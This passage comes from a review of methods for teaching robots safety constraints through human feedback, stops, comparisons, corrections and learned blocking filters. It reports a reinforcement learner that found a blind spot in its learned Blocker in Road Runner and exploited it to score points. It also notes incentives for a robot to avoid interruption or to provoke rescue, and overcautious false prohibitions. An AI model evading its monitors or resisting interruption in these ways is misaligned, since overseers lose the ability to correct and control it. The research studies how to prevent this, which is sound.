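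The chance that a segment is safe can be calculated as the product of the chances that each of its steps is safe, but over a long segment this product can become so small that training is unstable. If a network rates each of 500 steps 99% safe, the segment comes out at 0.7%. Chirra and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a *surrogate loss*, a simpler error measure that is never lower than the original. They give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the steps. Unsafe steps are always labelled correctly, because one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe, but a safe step is mislabelled whenever its segment contains an unsafe one.

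If a step appears in safe segments with frequency d_g and in unsafe ones with frequency d_b, the best estimate under this loss is

$$p_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

and the robot forbids anything below one half. Suppose the robot has to pass the lifts before it reaches the corridor where it usually shoves somebody. Passing the lifts is innocent, but it turns up 30 times in unsafe segments and 10 times in safe ones. Its estimate is 10/40, or 0.25, and the robot wrongly forbids it.

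Chirra and colleagues expect this error to shrink with more data or shorter segments, but more data from the same behaviour won't reduce it, because 300 and 100 give the same 0.25. To correct the error, the robot has to start passing the lifts without shoving anyone afterwards. A robot that avoids the lifts never does this, so the false prohibition prevents its own correction. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the most recent feedback, the robot became overly conservative, and they suspect this loop was one of the causes.

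Because all these errors are on the side of caution, any policy that stays within the limit on the learned costs also stays within it on the true costs. This safety guarantee assumes that every act in every situation has appeared in the feedback, that the classifier finds the best estimate exactly, that the limit itself is known, and that the labels are correct. If a shove appears in 20 segments and the nurse overlooks it in 12 that are otherwise harmless, the shove's estimate is 0.6 and the robot permits it.

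RLSF also limits how often it requests labels. The program converts each state to a short binary code, so that similar states usually share one, and keeps track of which codes have appeared in the runs the trainer has seen. It shows her a new run only if the run contains enough new codes. Requests become less frequent as the robot's behaviour stabilises. In one comparison, with roughly 2,000 runs for each method, this worked better than choosing runs at random or those with the least certain classifications.

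Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated benchmark tasks, using a script in place of the trainer. In seven of them, it achieved roughly 80% or more of the performance of the best run of a standard method that knew the true costs. In one task, a robot had to circle without leaving a permitted strip. It left the strip on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for two rival methods that received feedback on every run. The researchers also reused the learned costs to train a robot with a different body, which left the strip on 0.18% of steps but did the task somewhat less well than one trained on the true costs.

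For the harder tasks, the script had to label every step. Where the robot had to avoid small obstacles, collisions were too brief to find in a long segment. One such task took 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, nearly eight million labels. In the driving tasks, the untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the system can't learn to tell safe from unsafe behaviour if every label is the same. A hospital robot that starts with few restrictions could have this problem in its first week.

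*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) tries to learn from one label per run, without being told the limit. Its model estimates the chance that a run is still safe after each step, and scores the step by the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If the chance goes from 0.95 to 0.90 as the robot turns a corner, the turn scores 0.95. If a shove then lowers the chance to 0.18, the shove scores 0.2. Driving on afterwards leaves the chance at 0.18 and scores 1, so the shove doesn't lower the scores for the rest of the trip. Scores can never exceed 1, so the method assumes that later good conduct cannot undo a harm. Low and Kumar report performance close to that of a method with full knowledge of the constraints, again with a script supplying the labels. The model still has to learn which step caused the drop by comparing runs, so a shove that always follows the lifts remains hard to separate from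 them.

### Which of two runs was worse

A trainer can also compare two runs and pick the safer one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring run 1 depends on the difference between the two runs' estimated costs Ĉ:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C_2-\hat C_1)}}$$

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that this model learns the order of costs well but not their size. The size matters when the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 20, and a policy has nine runs with a true cost of 10 and one with a cost of 150. The average is 24, which is over the limit. A model could rank all ten runs correctly but estimate the bad one at 40. The average would then be 13, and the policy would look safe. Li and colleagues argue that real costs are often lopsided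 like this because one accident tends to lead to others.

Their remedy is a *dead zone*. Besides making the comparisons, the trainer labels each run safe or unsafe. They train the model to score unsafe runs above the threshold plus a margin, rather than just above the threshold, which stretches the top of the scale. During training, the program adjusts the margin so that the share of runs it predicts are unsafe matches the share the trainer labels unsafe. They compared this method with the standard model and with RLSF on six simulated robot tasks, two of which appear here.

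| Method | Reaching a goal: reward | Cost (limit 20) | Pressing buttons: reward | Cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs known | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Comparisons with dead zone | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
| Comparisons, standard model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

The standard model breaks both limits, while RLSF is so cautious that it hardly does the task. Chirra and colleagues got much better results from RLSF on a similar goal task, but they labelled every step. When they used longer segments on that task, the overestimate increased greatly. Li and colleagues also blame the segments, so RLSF probably did poorly here because the labels were coarse.

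The robot also became overcautious when the dead zone's margin was too large, and the method assumes that the trainer never makes a mistake or contradicts herself. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, are an exception to the reliance on artificial trainers. They tested a related method, which learns from recorded behaviour, with both real human and synthetic feedback, and report that it consistently learned safe policies with high rewards.

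### The moment of stepping in

When a trainer takes hold of a robot to correct it, her timing also reveals something. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this using 3,585 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm that puts shapes into matching holes. The constraint was practical rather than moral, since the arm had to release each shape in exactly the right place for it to drop in.

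They trained a network to predict when a person would step in, based on seven features of the arm's movement, such as how directly it was heading for the hole and how easy its goal was to recognize. It predicted this better than a network given only a measure of how inefficient the movement was. People seem to step in for several reasons at once, which counts against any formula that reduces the decision to a single quantity.

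Wang and colleagues then used the timing of a correction to infer the goal. For each place on the board where a shape might belong, they estimated how likely a person would have been to step in at that moment if that place were the right one. Combined with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first pushed it, this improved the robot's guess about the goal, as long as the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement. With those included, the guess was worse than one based on position alone. Timing did not improve the guess once the person had let go, because people released the arm very close to the right place. So timing helped the robot guess sooner but did not help it learn the limit more exactly. Wang and colleagues think timing might help more in complicated tasks, where the end of a correction reveals less about the goal.

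A follow-up by Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses the period before the correction more directly. It turns 876 of the corrections into sets of comparisons. Each moment before the person steps in counts as slightly worse than the previous one, on the theory that people put up with a decline until it has gone too far. After the person steps in, each point on the corrected path counts as better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned.

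Breaking the correction into 30 matched points made the estimate of the goal much more accurate. On a scale where zero is perfect, the mismatch between the estimated and true goal was 0.07 with the points and 0.70 when the whole corrected path counted as a single comparison. The comparisons from before the correction were better for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well at estimating the goal and predicting when people would step in, including with people it had not trained on. Nobody has yet used these estimates to control a robot, so it is unknown whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

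The theory of steady decline is also an assumption about which actions were to blame for the correction. If the nurse in the corridor had only looked up late, that assumption would be wrong, and the robot would treat ten seconds of ordinary driving as a gradual decline into misconduct.

### Changing the scene instead of the robot

When a person drags a robot away from a patient, the robot's speed, route length and distance from the wall also change, so the correction alone doesn't show which change the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes leaving the robot's movement unchanged and having the person move the objects around it until the movement becomes acceptable. The system can then infer that the objects the person moved were what mattered.

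The test used a simulated scene with a laptop and a cup side by side, where the robot should keep away from the laptop only. When the corrections moved the robot, every model tested learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop, one model, which describes each object by its type and its position relative to the robot's hand, learned something close to the right rule. Two other models learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method without enough information about the scene couldn't connect the rule to the laptop at all.

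They also tried a rule that the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. For this test they moved the robot and added examples with a closed cup, in which no position was better than any other. The older method learned the same rule for both cups because it could not represent whether a cup was open. The two models that had learned too wide an area around the laptop made almost no errors with the closed cup.

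Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study, but the idea suits the hospital robot well. In a simulator, the nurse could replay the shove with an empty trolley in the patient's place and keep everything else the same. If she finds the replay acceptable, the system can rule out speed, the wall and the damp floor as reasons for her correction.

### Why comparisons leave less ambiguity than stops

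Larian and colleagues measured four kinds of feedback, and emergency stops ranked last. They also prove that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than unlimited stops. Half of the proof follows almost directly from how they define a stop, which is as a preference for standing still over carrying on along the same path. That preference is itself a comparison, so a trainer who can make every comparison can express everything a stop can.

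The other half covers the comparisons that stops leave out. A stop compares continuing along a path with halting partway, so the resulting inequality involves only features that occur on that path. If the nurse stops every run in which the robot is about to shove a patient, and every run in which it is about to shove a porter, she has shown that both are worse than standing still, but not which of the two is worse. She could show that by comparing one recording of each. The proof requires at least one such ranking that no combination of stops would settle, so it doesn't apply to very simple environments.

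But with little feedback, stops can teach more than comparisons. They did in simulated mazes with lava when the program chose both at random. The stops came at the edge of the lava, which mattered most, while two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. A nurse's stops are likely to have the same advantage, since she presses the button when something serious is about to happen. She could keep the stop button for emergencies and compare a few recordings at the end of her shift.

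### When the next ward is different

No amount of feedback from one place can separate features that always occur together there. Suppose every patient on the ward uses a walking frame, and every frame has a patient behind it. Write the robot's weights as a pair, with the patient first and the frame second. Any two runs differ by the same number of patients as frames, so every comparison has the form

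$$w^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}k\\k\end{pmatrix}=k\,(w_{\text{patient}}+w_{\text{frame}})$$

Only the sum of the weights for the patient and the frame affects how well they fit the nurse's feedback, so (−10, 0), (0, −10) and (−5, −5) all account for every stop, correction and comparison the nurse could give on that ward. On the next ward, a patient sits in a wheelchair and an empty frame stands against the wall. With weights of (−10, 0), the robot keeps clear of the patient and ignores the frame, while with (0, −10) it keeps clear of the frame and pushes past the patient.

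Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a second environment allows differences between paths that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, some set of wrong weights fits all possible feedback from the first but fails in the second. In 200 small random layouts, the weights that fitted all the best behaviour occupied anything from a thin wedge to a large region.

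One remedy is a program that first picks the environments that expose the most new inequalities, then picks feedback within them. The robot then did almost as well as possible on mazes that were not used in the teaching, and better than with the same amount of feedback spread at random. Stops were again the least efficient signal. In the lava mazes they needed 12 environments on average, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations. The program works because its simulated teacher already knows the true weights and can see which environments would reveal them. A nurse might not realise that she has never seen an empty frame in the corridor until the robot swerves around one. But she could settle the question on the first ward by telling the robot that she was worried about the patient, not the frame.

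RLSF would request a label here only if the wheelchair changes the robot's code for the situation. If the robot's sensors reduce the patient and the wheelchair to "obstacle, one metre wide", the code may match that of a trolley it has passed many times, and the robot won't ask for a label. RLSF's safety guarantee doesn't help either, because the trainer's labels concern trolleys. The theorem about environments assumes that the features are on the list. When they aren't, the robot has no way to represent the difference between a person and a trolley, however often the nurse corrects it.

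## Can a trainer prevent harm during learning, and how much time does it take?

A robot that learns only from punishment has to do something wrong before it can learn that it was wrong. The nurse presses "bad" once the walking frame is on the floor. If she stops the robot a second earlier, nobody gets hurt, but she has to keep watching because she doesn't know in advance when she will need to stop it. How much harm she can prevent depends mostly on how many hours somebody can watch the robot, and on whether a program can take over.

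### Why punishment comes too late

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a learner that has two untried acts to choose from. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the learner can observe tells them apart, so it can only guess. Most learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can make up for any mistake later, for example because the game restarts. That assumption fails in a hospital, where an injury to a patient's hip can be permanent.

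One violation is also rarely enough to teach the robot a constraint. Most learning programs change the policy in small steps, so that a single misleading signal doesn't ruin it. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of pushing past a patient, and each punished shove lowers that chance by a tenth of its current value. It would take 43 shoves to bring the chance below 1%.

If the nurse intervenes before contact, the robot can get all 43 lessons without touching anyone, because it only has to propose the shove. This works when she can see the act coming and there is a safe alternative at the last moment, as with a shove in a corridor. It doesn't work if the robot took the wrong medicine from the pharmacy an hour ago.

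### Block, substitute and penalise

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, turned this idea into a training scheme at a time when game-playing agents usually started from nothing and needed millions of frames of practice. At every step, a person sees the situation and the act the agent proposes. If the act is acceptable, it goes ahead. If it isn't, the person blocks it and sends a safe act to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward it would have earned. In the hospital, the nurse would block the shove, the robot would wait behind the patient, and its learning program would record the shove as having gone badly. (The penalty also gives a robot a reason to avoid being interrupted, which is a separate problem.)

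Saunders and colleagues aim to block "catastrophes", acts that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

Nobody can check 100 million frames by hand, so the program records each proposed act with the person's decision and trains a classifier, the "Blocker", to make the same decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, the person leaves and the Blocker stays on permanently. It blocks any act whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold. To avoid missing a violation, the researchers could start with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless acts, and raise it until the agent was able to learn the game.

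The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games and chose which events counted as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. An overseer can prevent each of these just before it happens, even without being good at the game. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

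Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. This fiftyfold reduction is a good result for a video game, but a hospital robot that made one choice a second and shoved someone once in every 10,000 choices would still do so about three times in an eight-hour shift.

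The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. A hospital could therefore keep a good Blocker when it replaces the robot's driving software, at least if the forbidden act is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

### Punished but not blocked

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that began under the same human blocking but later received only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a whole game, so no catastrophe was ever worth causing. The rate of catastrophes fell to a low level in all three games but showed no sign of reaching zero.

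There were two likely reasons the Pong agent entered the forbidden zone. It picked its moves partly at random, so it might have entered by chance, or further training might have erased what it had learned. To separate the two, the researchers counted how often an agent still under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe, with the randomness and the learning each switched on or off.

| Attempts per game | Still learning | Learning switched off |
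|---|---|---|
| Moves partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone raised the rate of attempts. Switching off the learning alone cut it by three quarters, and doing both eliminated the attempts. This is strong evidence of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses an old lesson because new training changes the weights that stored it. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties for entering it, so nothing in its new experience preserves the lesson. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic move still ranged from one in a billion to three in ten. At three in ten, the agent would soon make the move again, receive the penalty and relearn the lesson.

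The researchers ran this test only on Pong, and forgetting may not explain the other two games. In Space Invaders, the learning program cut every reward and penalty to the same size, so the penalty may have been too small. But the Pong result shows that a long record of good behaviour doesn't guarantee that a robot still has the constraint. If the hospital robot keeps learning after the nurse stops supervising it, it needs either a permanent filter or regular practice on the old cases.

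### Twenty minutes of checking labels

The Road Runner agent could score more points by exploiting gaps in its filter. In this game, dying at exactly the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. Learning agents often find this strategy and use it.

The first version of the Blocker seemed to prevent these deaths, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because that position looked different from others. The agent found this behaviour through random trials, not through a plan to deceive anyone, and training reinforced it because it scored points and got past the Blocker.

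Saunders and colleagues looked for labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames the Blocker had trained on, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and trained it again. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The overseers were researchers working on a game they had chosen, yet in a few hours they had made enough mistakes to seriously weaken the filter. A nurse at the end of a night shift will probably make more, so her hospital should set aside time for somebody to review her labels.

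### What a catastrophe costs in hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a short formula:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

C is the total time, and t is the time a person needs to judge one observation. N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see before it can recognise them reliably, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to get through for each catastrophe that turns up. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, a catastrophe came up once in 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 of them:

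$$0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\ \text{seconds}\approx4.4\ \text{hours}$$

The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to move the paddle into the forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen. Once it had learned not to, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

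Collecting examples of what the robot should never do takes longer when the robot already behaves well or when the relevant situations are rare. Saunders and colleagues considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms full of ledges, and supposed that walking off a ledge was a catastrophe. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch those frames. The researchers concluded that their scheme, as built, would not scale.

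Those figures are based on 2017 technology, and some terms in the formula have probably improved since. The Blocker was a small network that had to learn from raw pixels what a paddle was. A present-day vision model can already tell a patient from a trolley, so it may need far fewer examples. But if it needed 12 instead of 120, the 110 days would only fall to 11. Reducing ρ helps more. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, and letting the overseer take breaks while the agent is far from danger. A nurse could also stage near misses with an empty walking frame and collect a month's worth of examples in an afternoon.

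### Asking before acting

Another way to save the trainer's time is to let the robot decide when it needs her. Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, had the learner stop and ask whenever its surroundings were unfamiliar. It picks two possible acts and asks the trainer, or "parent", which is better. The parent can choose one, accept either or reject both, in which case the learner has to come up with two more. The chance that it asks is

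$$p^{f}$$

where f is the number of times it has already asked in surroundings like these, and p is a setting between 0 and 1. The learner always asks the first time. With p at 0.5, it asks half the time after one earlier question and a quarter of the time after two. With p at 0.99, it still asks 90% of the time after ten.

In familiar surroundings, the learner acts without asking and sometimes records what it does, so the parent can later compare pairs of recordings. It trains its policy directly to choose the behaviour the parent preferred. Many systems instead estimate a reward from such comparisons and then search for the behaviour with the highest reward, which here would have involved trying dangerous acts.

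The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated mazes designed to reproduce particular safety problems. In one, the learner had to reach a goal on an island without falling into the water. Each method ran 1,000 times, and the table gives the averages up to the point where the learner had found the best route.

| Method | Falls into the water | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
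|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Asking, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Asking, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The parent gave about the same number of answers in the second and fourth rows, 51 and 49, but falls dropped from 47 to less than one because the answers in the fourth row came before the act. The remaining falls came from steps on which the learner, by chance, did not query the parent. With p at 0.5, the parent gave only 31 answers, 18 fewer than in the fourth row, but the learner fell about 14 more times. That trade-off may be acceptable in a simulated lake.

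A learner that only copies its parent's choices can't do better than its parent, so Frye and Feige gradually lengthened the recorded clips that the parent compared. In their garden gridworld, the parent's own routine was to walk clockwise around the edge, watering any dry plant on the way. At first the parent compared single moves, and preferred a move in the wrong direction if it watered a plant immediately. Once the learner had mastered single moves, the parent compared clips of two moves, then three, then four. A longer clip lets the parent see that an odd first move leads to a better result, even if the parent would never have thought of that move.

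In a two-move clip, the learner picks the first move with its new policy and the last with the policy it learned from single moves. Otherwise it might end on a clever move whose benefit comes later, and the parent, who sees only the clip, would rate it lower. Frye and Feige call this process *maturation*. The parent's own routine watered about two plants in ten steps, while the matured learner came close to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five. (Frye and Feige had removed a bucket of water from that learner's garden, because stepping in it made every plant look watered.) Training in this small grid garden took 1,000 answers at each of the four clip lengths, or 4,000 in total.

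Some of the teaching carried over to new mazes. Learners that had been through 20 or 40 mazes with a movable box needed fewer questions to learn ten new ones safely. A manufacturer could use this to do most of the teaching before the robot reaches the hospital.

The parent in all these experiments was a program that knew the correct answer to every question. Frye and Feige say that future tests should relax this assumption. The assumption matters most for the longer clips, because a nurse who compares two one-minute recordings may prefer the faster delivery and overlook a shove in the middle. Frye and Feige's measure of familiarity also counted how often the learner had asked while surrounded by the same four squares, but a hospital corridor never looks exactly the same twice.

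### How many questions a guarantee takes

The guarantees are much harder to get for a robot that never sees the same situation twice, because it has to rely on what it learned in similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that if the share of steps on which a learner asks its mentor for help falls towards zero, then in the worst case the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

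The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer. Asking about one section gives the learner no information about the others. A learner that seldom asks doesn't learn the answers for most sections, so it has to guess when it lands in one of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the risks add up until disaster is almost certain.

Real rules are seldom that erratic. If the mentor's policy belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn by ordinary means, the learner can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. This result also depends on *local generalisation*, meaning that an act the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues extended the result to learners that also have to do their task well. The learner works out what it would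 do, then looks for the most similar past case in which the mentor recommended that act. If that case is too different from the current one, the learner asks for help.

Over T steps, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out the constants, a robot that makes a million choices would ask up to 100,000 questions if two measurements were enough, and up to about 534,000 if it needed ten. Since this is an upper limit, a real robot might ask far fewer. But a camera supplies a great deal more than ten measurements, and as their number grows, the guarantee comes close to letting the robot ask at every step. Plaut and colleagues say themselves that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. What they have proved is that a learner can become both safe and independent without being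 told in advance which acts are dangerous.

The barrier method of Chen and colleagues doesn't need a mentor to approve individual acts. It must try slightly altered versions of the policy to determine which way to adjust it, and its guarantee against crossing the limit also covers those versions.

Besides a safe starting policy, the guarantee requires that people's answers depend on the true quality of what they are judging, in a pattern the method knows in advance. It also requires that, whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some small change would move it away from all of them at once. This last condition may fail where norms conflict, as they do for the robot caught between a patient and an emergency bed.

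The method also uses an enormous number of human answers. To get within ε of the best permitted policy, it needs a number that grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-8}+d^{5}\varepsilon^{-7}$$

where d is the number of parameters in training. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256. In the language-model test, which trained eight parameters, each round used 256 safety verdicts on each of 1,024 replies. It also used 256 judgements of helpfulness and 256 of harmlessness on each of 512 pairs. That comes to 524,288 answers a round, or about 157 million over 300 rounds. A program simulated all of them. At the 0.8 seconds per judgement of the Pong experiment, one person would need four years without sleep, and reading a reply takes longer than glancing at a paddle.

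Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a smaller, made-up problem with six situations and three possible acts, once with about 1.3 billion simulated answers and once with about 41 million. It never broke a limit in either run, while a multiplier method did so in about two thirds of its rounds. The finished policy fell short of the best possible score of 5.31 by 0.58 with more answers and by 0.93 with fewer. This suggests that a trainer could give less feedback without the method breaking limits, because it becomes more cautious, though it then does the task less well. In a hospital, that is better than breaking limits, but 41 million answers is still a lot for such a small problem.

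### Robots that people correct by hand

Recent work on robot arms needs far less human time than these theories imply, partly because the robots no longer start from nothing and partly because the researchers don't require a guarantee. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started with a large pretrained model that could already attempt household tasks. A person took over whenever the arm went wrong. A second model learned from these corrections what a person would change about a proposed movement and how consistent people were about it. The robot then had to stay close to the human correction in the joints where people were consistent, but had more freedom in the others.

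This turns corrections into a constraint on precision rather than ethics. It also avoids the common mistake of treating every detail of a correction as intended. On a phone-charging task, the corrections varied about three times as much in some joints as in others.

After about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and 25 to 70 further practice episodes per task, the robots succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for the next best method in the main comparison. People controlled the arm for 12.2% of the practice steps when it plugged in a phone charger, 17% when it hung up a snack packet and 65.3% when it aligned a cloth. If the snack episodes lasted 30 to 60 seconds each, practice took 35 to 70 minutes, and a person had to be present throughout but steered for about 6 to 12 minutes.

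Other researchers have tried to automate the helper. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it back towards a more promising position. Human interventions fell by 57% and the success rate rose by 8.6%. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the helper keeps learning alongside the robot. It chooses whether to leave the robot alone, guide it back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a programmed routine. It also withholds help at regular intervals to test what the robot can now do by itself, because it could otherwise keep doing a job that the robot has already learned.

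| Method | Success rate | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Person corrects the robot | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| *UniIntervene* | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 89.67% | 0.77% |

These are averages over five tasks on a real arm, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The older helper cut human control by about two thirds but didn't improve success on these tasks, so its reported gain may depend on the task. The drop to 0.77% is still remarkable, but it doesn't count the time people spent watching. Lin and colleagues also kept a human override as a safety measure outside the system.

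The timing of people's interventions also makes it harder to use such helpers against harm. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. People tended to step in after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while, but the quality of its immediate move was nearly the same whether or not they took over. Their corrections were often worse than what a well-trained robot would have done.

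Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a bonus for the steps a person guided, which makes it more likely to explore in that direction. This could easily backfire, because reinforcement learning normally also credits the actions that led up to a reward, and here those include the mistake the person corrected. A robot might learn to get stuck in order to be rescued, much as the crowding robot could collect praise for backing off. To prevent this, the team judges everything before the correction using a second estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonus. Success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

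Those supervisors were helping with a task, and the main risk was that the robot would stall. A helper that has learned to look for lost progress would not stop a robot that shoves a patient aside, because the robot would still be making progress down the corridor.

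## Do reasons teach more than punishments?

Suppose the nurse's training succeeds, and the hospital robot waits behind every patient for a year. A critic can still object that it has learned to obey without learning anything about morality. The nurse pressed "bad" after each shove and the policy changed, but no part of the robot represents the fact that a patient who falls may break a hip. If she had pressed "good" instead, the same learning program would have produced a robot that shoves patients.

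According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, children can distinguish morality from convention and can disagree with authorities and prevailing norms. For example, a child may think it wrong to hit a classmate even if the teacher allows it. A robot that learns only from approval, by contrast, has no grounds to disagree with its trainer, because the trainer's verdicts are its only evidence.

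*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes an agent that Riedl and Harrison trained to fetch a medicine in a simulated "Pharmacy World". They rewarded it for each step that followed the plot of a set of crowdsourced stories and punished it for each step that didn't, and it learned to get the medicine legitimately instead of stealing it. But the training punished any departure from the stories, so it treated stealing as the same kind of mistake as doing things in an unusual order.

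### Is acceptable conduct enough?

Rolf, Crook and Steil, who work on robots that develop through social interaction, argue that people should judge a machine's behaviour by whether it is socially acceptable rather than by an ideal standard of ethics. They think social feedback can be enough to teach acceptable behaviour. Much human behaviour seems to work this way. For example, a hospital visitor who lowers his voice only because people glare at him still lets the patients sleep.

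Sharkey doubts that anyone should call such behaviour moral, because words like "ethical" suggest abilities the machine doesn't have and make it easier for people to forget their own responsibility for what it does. She would describe a robot that keeps another robot from falling into a hole as a safety device. In her view, moral competence matters when the right answer is ambiguous and depends on understanding a social situation, as when a robot minding children has to decide whether to stop a game. She argues for keeping robots out of such roles because they lack that understanding. She also reports a criticism of Arkin's military work, that a program following preinstalled rules, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an immoral order.

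The dispute over the word "moral" makes no difference to the patient in the corridor. The nurse has already covered that case, so the robot behaves the same way whether it obeys her or understands her reasons. Obedience and understanding can lead to different behaviour in cases she never covered. Giving the robot reasons might help there, whether or not the result deserves to be called moral.

### Default rules and a moral judge

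*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that takes reasons as feedback. The paper uses the philosopher John Horty's logic, which is built from *default rules*. A default rule X → φ (phi) means that the fact X is a reason for the duty φ. The rule is called a "default" because the duty holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority overrides it.

The trainer, called a *moral judge*, stays silent while the agent meets its duties. When the agent misses one, the judge reports the duty and the fact that grounded it. This removes most of the guesswork about what a correction referred to. When the nurse pressed stop in the corridor, the scene had five features, so the robot had 31 candidate rules to consider. If a judge had said "wait, because there is a patient ahead", it would have had only one. GenEth had to induce its principles from an ethicist's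 verdicts, but here the judge states the principle along with the verdict.

The agent then updates its rules:

$$\mathcal{D}\leftarrow\mathcal{D}\cup\{X\to\varphi\},\qquad \delta<(X\to\varphi)\ \text{ for every other }\delta\in S^*$$

𝒟 is the set of rules the agent has learned, S\* is the set of rules it was acting on when the judge objected, and < means "has lower priority than". So the agent adds the judge's rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it was acting on.

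Before each move, the agent checks which facts hold and which duties they trigger. Two duties conflict if no available move fulfills both. In that case, the agent follows the one with higher priority. If neither has priority, it picks one at random so that it can still act.

### Two corrections at the bridge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of this agent. A robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. People walk about nearby, and some fall in. If the robot moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it may push them in. Nobody can get out of the river without the robot's help.

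Suppose the judge has already taught the robot not to push, because someone is on the bridge. Now a person falls in while the bridge is empty. The robot has no rule about this, so it carries on with its delivery, and the judge objects: "Rescue, because someone is drowning." The robot adds this rule without ranking it against another, because it wasn't acting on any other rule.

On a later trip, someone is drowning while another person stands on the bridge directly in front of the robot. The quickest way to the drowning person is straight ahead, but moving that way could push the person on the bridge. The duties to rescue and not to push conflict, and neither has priority, so the robot picks one at random. If it picks "don't push", only the move forward is forbidden, so it sidesteps towards its delivery point while the person in the water drowns. The judge objects in the same words as before.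 The robot already has the rule about rescue, so this time it changes only the ranking.

| Point in training | Rules | Priority |
|---|---|---|
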